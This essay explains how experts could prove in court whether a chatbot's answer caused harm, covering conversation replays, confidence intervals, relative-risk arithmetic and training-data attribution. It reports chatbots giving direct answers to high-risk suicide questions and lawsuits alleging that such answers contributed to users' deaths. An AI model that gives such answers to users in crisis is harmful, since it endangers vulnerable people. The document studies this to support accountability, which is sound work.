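A language model writes an answer by repeatedly calculating a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, and the software usually draws one at random. The same message can therefore get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one another time, and a log shows only the answer this user got.

An expert can test whether that answer was a fluke by loading the stored conversation up to the user's last message, running the same model version on it many times, and counting the harmful replies. The expert then repeats the test on a version with a different safeguard. Suppose the user's version gives a harmful answer in 120 of 1,000 runs (12%) and a version with a stricter safeguard does so in 30 of 1,000 (3%). The difference is 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6.7 to 11.3 points. With only 100 runs of each version and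 the same rates, the interval would be about 1.8 to 16.2 points.

The 95% means that if the expert repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true difference. It is a mistake to say that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. The new edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* warns judges about this error, but the glossary to its epidemiology chapter still defines confidence intervals incorrectly, according to *Reference Manual 4th Edition Corrects Some, Not All, Mistakes on Confidence Intervals* (2026) on the legal blog Tortini.

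The stricter safeguard cut the harmful answers from 120 to 30, so there is roughly a 75% chance or better that it would have prevented the logged answer this user received. That probability is well above "more likely than not", but so far the comparison proves only what caused the answer.

Researchers already run small replays of this kind. In *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026), an experiment on two models that can use tools, a program rebuilt archived conversations byte for byte. It then continued each one three times from the same random seed, changing only the result a tool returned.

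### What a faithful replay needs

*HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for recording what AI agents do, lists what is needed to reproduce a run: the random seed and sampling settings, a code identifying the exact model version, and every response from outside tools. Where exact reproduction is impossible, the design uses repeated runs with intervals instead, as in the example above.

Replaying a chatbot's answer also requires the instructions and memories that an event recorder for AI would store, plus any filter that checked the answer before the user saw it. A memory saved in March may explain an answer given in April, so if the developer kept the conversation but overwrote the memory, the replay will not use the same inputs as the original.

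Filters and instructions can change a model's answers a great deal. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions about suicide to five models in March 2026. They asked each model every question 100 times through the public website and 100 times through the API, collecting 30,000 answers. On the questions that clinicians rated most dangerous, the models answered directly in 743 of 3,000 API runs (24.8%) but in only 138 of 3,000 website runs (4.6%).

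An expert who could use only the API might therefore overstate fivefold how often ordinary users got such an answer. The expert could also understate the rate, since Gemini, Google's chatbot, answered directly a little more often on its website than through the API when all the questions are counted. Direct answers are not always harmful, because some of the questions were requests for help with suicidal thoughts. Each run consisted of a single question, with memory switched off where possible, so the study cannot show how a model behaves after months of conversation.

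Long conversations are difficult to replay even with full access. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that some users drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and that the risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. If an expert replays only the last message, the original model's earlier replies remain in the conversation and may lead even a safer version to answer badly. If the expert starts from the first message, the safer version soon replies differently, and the user's next recorded message no longer fits. Another AI could play the user from then on, but the result would depend on how well it imitated the user, who may be dead.

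Heavy use also weakens the comparison between versions. Suppose a user reached 20 such moments, and each answer was independent of the others. If each answer had a 12% chance of being harmful, he had a 92% chance of receiving at least one harmful answer. At 3%, he would still have had a 46% chance. Over 20 moments, the stricter safeguard only halves that risk, and the developer can say that he might well have received a harmful answer anyway. His family could reply that several harmful answers do more damage than one.

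None of this is possible if the model no longer exists. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights also covers models in significant internal use from November 2025 onwards. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025) that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Claude Opus 3, retired on January 5, 2026, was the first model to complete the full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. But Anthropic did not mention instructions, filters or users' memories in its promise, and a replay with the right weights but a different filter could be off by as much as the API tests were.

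### Deciding which answers were harmful

OpenAI has itself compared GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, with a new version of GPT-5 on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians judged the models' answers and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model, in a sample of 630. OpenAI chose conversations likely to produce bad answers, so the figure does not describe ordinary use.

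The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether an answer was undesirable. Lawyers on each side would exploit that disagreement. The expert should therefore define a harmful answer before the first run and use graders who don't know which version produced each answer.

The Raines could cite the 52% figure to argue that a safer design was possible. OpenAI could answer that it was not yet possible in April 2025, six months before the company published the comparison. California law bars using later improvements to prove negligence, but the state's Supreme Court has allowed them as evidence in claims over defective products.

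### From the answer to the injury

A replay shows how the model would have responded but, like the transcript, not what the person would have done. If a jury accepts a 75% chance that a stricter safeguard would have prevented the harmful answer, and a 60% chance that the user would have survived had the model not given it, a statistician for the developer could multiply the two and get 45%, which is less than half. Courts don't usually ask jurors to do this arithmetic, and "substantial factor" is a looser test, but a claimant with strong replay evidence can still have a weak case on causation.

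The gap is small when someone asks a practical question and acts on the reply, as Lucía did, but wide when the harm grows out of a long relationship with a chatbot. In those cases the family needs other evidence, such as messages in which the user explains what he is about to do and why.

The gap nearly disappears when software causes the harm by itself. *AUDITA* (2026) describes a method for investigating incidents involving several AI agents. The method discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome, identifies which of the remaining commands the outcome depended on, and reports a cause only after replaying the incident to check. In a case like the Medicare breach, an expert could in principle replay the whole chain of events up to the intrusion, because no human decision interrupts it.

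### Comparing rates across users

Even if nobody can know what one person would have done without the chatbot, an expert can compare the rate of harm among people who used it with the rate among similar people who didn't. The ratio of the first rate to the second is the relative risk.

Suppose a certain injury affects 10 in every 100,000 non-users a year and 30 in every 100,000 users, a relative risk of 3. Of the 30 injured users, 10 would have been injured anyway and the chatbot accounts for the other 20. An injured user picked at random therefore has a 67% chance of being one of the 20. The general formula is:

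Probability of causation = 1 − (1 ÷ relative risk)

At a relative risk of 1.5, 33% of cases among exposed people are attributable to the exposure, and at a relative risk of 2, the share is 50%. Some American courts have therefore let a jury decide specific causation when studies show that exposure more than doubles the risk, as Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) explain in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter in the third edition of the judges' manual. They stress that this is a legal adaptation, since epidemiologists study groups and do not determine what made one person ill. The manual's fourth edition came out on December 31, 2025, according to Mondaq's *New Manual on Scientific Evidence Offers Updated Rule 702 Roadmap for Courts*, and it keeps much of the chapter, according to Tortini.

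The formula works only if the exposure causes the extra injuries and the claimant resembles the people in the study. If the exposure brings forward an injury that would have happened later anyway, the formula understates the chance that the exposure played a part.

Another assumption is that the exposure protects nobody, which is especially doubtful for chatbots. Some users may have stayed alive because a chatbot persuaded them to call a helpline. If a chatbot prevented ten deaths and caused ten others, the relative risk would be 1 and the probability of causation calculated from it would be zero, even though the chatbot had caused ten deaths.

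An average can also hide a vulnerable group. In an example that Green and colleagues quote, an overall relative risk of 1.5 could combine a fivefold risk for 10% of people with a 1.1-fold risk for everyone else. Applying the formula to each group gives a probability of causation of 80% in the first and 9% in the second. A claimant whose conversations show that he belonged to the vulnerable 10% could have a good case even though the average relative risk is below 2.

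A claimant can also strengthen the case by ruling out other causes. If genes account for half of all cases of a disease and tests show that the claimant doesn't carry them, a relative risk just above 1.5 may be enough to prove causation. This seldom helps after a suicide, because the best-known competing cause, earlier depression, is usually present. Depression and a chatbot may also increase each other's effects. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer about tenfold and asbestos about fivefold, but together they raise it 50- to 60-fold, so neither separate figure gives the right answer for a worker exposed to both.

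### Users who were already at risk

People may turn to chatbots because they are already in distress, which would raise the injury rate among users even if the chatbots did no harm. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, a survey of 20,847 people, found that daily users of generative AI had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. The survey can't show whether the depression or the AI use came first. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a large study that followed people over time and found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI.

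The same article cites a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. This worrying figure rests on what teenagers remember, and only the logs could confirm it. Montag and Becker (2026), in *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?*, argue that mental illness has both genetic and environmental causes, so researchers studying AI should not look for a single cause.

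Developers hold better data than any survey could provide, covering more people than any hospital could assemble for a study. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* calculated that, with about 800 million users, the first figure represents roughly 1.2 million people a week.

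The company warns that these conversations are hard to detect because they are so rare. Suppose 150 of 100,000 users are at risk of suicide, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 135 users who are at risk and almost 1,000 who are not. A study that assumed every flagged user was suicidal would therefore be wrong about most of them.

OpenAI's figures also don't show what happened to users. A user who stops chatting may have died, recovered or switched to another chatbot. Calculating a relative risk of suicide would require matching accounts with death records, which would need legal authority and strict privacy controls.

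A developer could avoid much of the confounding by comparing people who received different model versions by chance, for example while it released an update to a random share of users. But even this is difficult because suicide is rare. Cantor and colleagues note that about 49,000 Americans died by suicide in 2023. That is roughly 12 a month for every million people. If a million users kept the old version for a month, another million got the new one, and the old version doubled the risk, we would expect about 24 deaths in the first group and 12 in the second. That gap could still be due to chance. A much larger test might show whether the version made a difference, or researchers could count something more common that the logs record, such as how often users move from sadness to planning suicide.

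### Tracing an answer to the training data

An expert might also want to know where the model learned to give such an answer. Influence functions estimate how an answer would change if the developer removed one document from the training data and trained the model again. Actually retraining a large model for each document would be impossibly expensive, so the method approximates the effect:

Influence of document d on answer a ≈ g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

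Here g(d) describes how document d pushes on the model's weights, and g(a) does the same for the answer. H describes the curvature of the training error as the weights change. Roughly, a document scores high if it pushed the weights toward producing the answer. H is too big to compute exactly for a large model, so researchers approximate it too.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues tested whether the method finds the right documents in *Under the Influence* (2026). They trained small models with and without the sentences containing a certain grammatical pattern or fact, and identified what each model learned only when those sentences were present. They then checked how many of the method's ten highest-scoring sentences came from that set. The best version of the method got 86% right for one pattern ("There are few cars") but only 30% for another ("The boy hurt himself"), for which an ordinary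 keyword search got 100%.

Facts were also hard to trace. The best scores were 35% with one collection of texts and 26% with Wikipedia. In the Wikipedia test, about two-thirds of the top results mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris without France. Those sentences may still have helped the model learn, so the method was not choosing at random. But an expert could not safely tell a jury that a particular web page had taught the model its answer. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such mistakes could lead to "unwarranted blame".

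Larger models have not given clearly better results. In earlier work on models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 top-ranked documents in only 30% to 55% of cases. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) reports that scores can also correspond weakly to what happens when someone changes the training data.

Even a perfect calculation would leave some doubt. Training starts from random numbers and takes the documents in a random order, so training twice on the same data can produce different models, as Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*. There may therefore be no single yes-or-no answer to whether the model would have given this answer without that document. Different attribution methods can also disagree, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution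 Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick the one that supports their claim.

It is simpler to check whether a model's answer repeats text from its training data. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds the passages that match word for word. It sorts the data in advance, like a book's index, so it can search 3.2 billion documents in about four and a half seconds. It works with any model whose full training data is available. Liu and colleagues caution that a match does not mean the document caused the answer.

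Small changes to a text can defeat this kind of search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that when items in longer pieces of code were renamed, OLMoTrace often failed to rank the code's true source first.

Without access to the training data, an outsider has to rely on membership tests, which look for signs that a model was trained on a text, such as assigning unusually high probability to its next words. The signal is weak because the texts a developer used closely resemble those it left out, according to *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026). To know how often a test gives a false alarm, an expert would also need a copy of the same model trained without the text, and the developer has no reason to make one. Jie Zhang and three colleagues put their conclusion in the title of a 2024 paper, *Membership inference attacks cannot prove that a model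 was trained on your data*. With these tests, the creator must discover the violation, prove it and sue, according to *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026).

The news publishers did not need any of these methods to show copying, because they could search the training data directly. Finding a forum post encouraging suicide in that data might help an injured person show that the developer filtered it carelessly, but would rarely prove where the model's answer came from.

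### What an expert can learn from outside and inside

| Question | By querying the public model | With access to weights, logs and documents |
|---|---|---|
| How often does it give a dangerous answer? | The rate for today's version, which may differ between website and API | The rate for the version the user had, with its instructions, filters and memories |
| Would another safeguard have changed the answer? | A guess, from comparing different products | A replay in which only that safeguard changes |
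| Did use of the chatbot raise the risk of harm? | Nothing, without surveys of users | Full usage histories, if someone can link them to health records |
| Was a text in the training data? | Weak statistical signs | A direct search |
| What did the developer know? | Nothing beyond what it has published | Safety records, test results and emails |

Outside tests are still worth doing because they are inexpensive, require no one's permission, and can give a claimant enough evidence to start a lawsuit or challenge a developer's own figures.

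Access to the weights is useful mainly because it lets an expert run the model, which also requires the developer's software and powerful computers. If the expert runs the tests on the developer's machines, they need proof that those machines are running the version the user talked to, such as a cryptographic fingerprint of the model recorded at the time of the conversation.

### Who could run the tests

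In American lawsuits, each side normally hires its own experts. They know what their client needs to prove and will look hard for weaknesses in the other side's tests. But each expert can choose the definition of harm, the number of test runs or the tracing method that suits the client, and a family's lawyers may struggle to match a developer's spending.

A judge can also appoint a neutral expert. In 1996 a federal judge overseeing thousands of suits about silicone breast implants appointed four scientists, who took two years to report that the evidence did not link the implants to the diseases the women alleged. The finding hurt the claimants, who could not easily dismiss it as the manufacturers' science. Courts in Europe and Latin America appoint experts more routinely, as the Vienna court did in the Dun & Bradstreet case.

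An independent laboratory would be the best place to run replays. The families suing over GPT-4o need many of the same tests on the same model, and it makes little sense for a dozen experts to each build the setup. A laboratory could hold sealed copies of retired models with their instructions and filters, use one published protocol, and charge the developer a fee that does not depend on the results. The parties' own experts could then argue about what the results mean. A judge in Medellín could send Lucía's conversation to the laboratory and get back a rate with a confidence interval, without anyone sending the model to Colombia.
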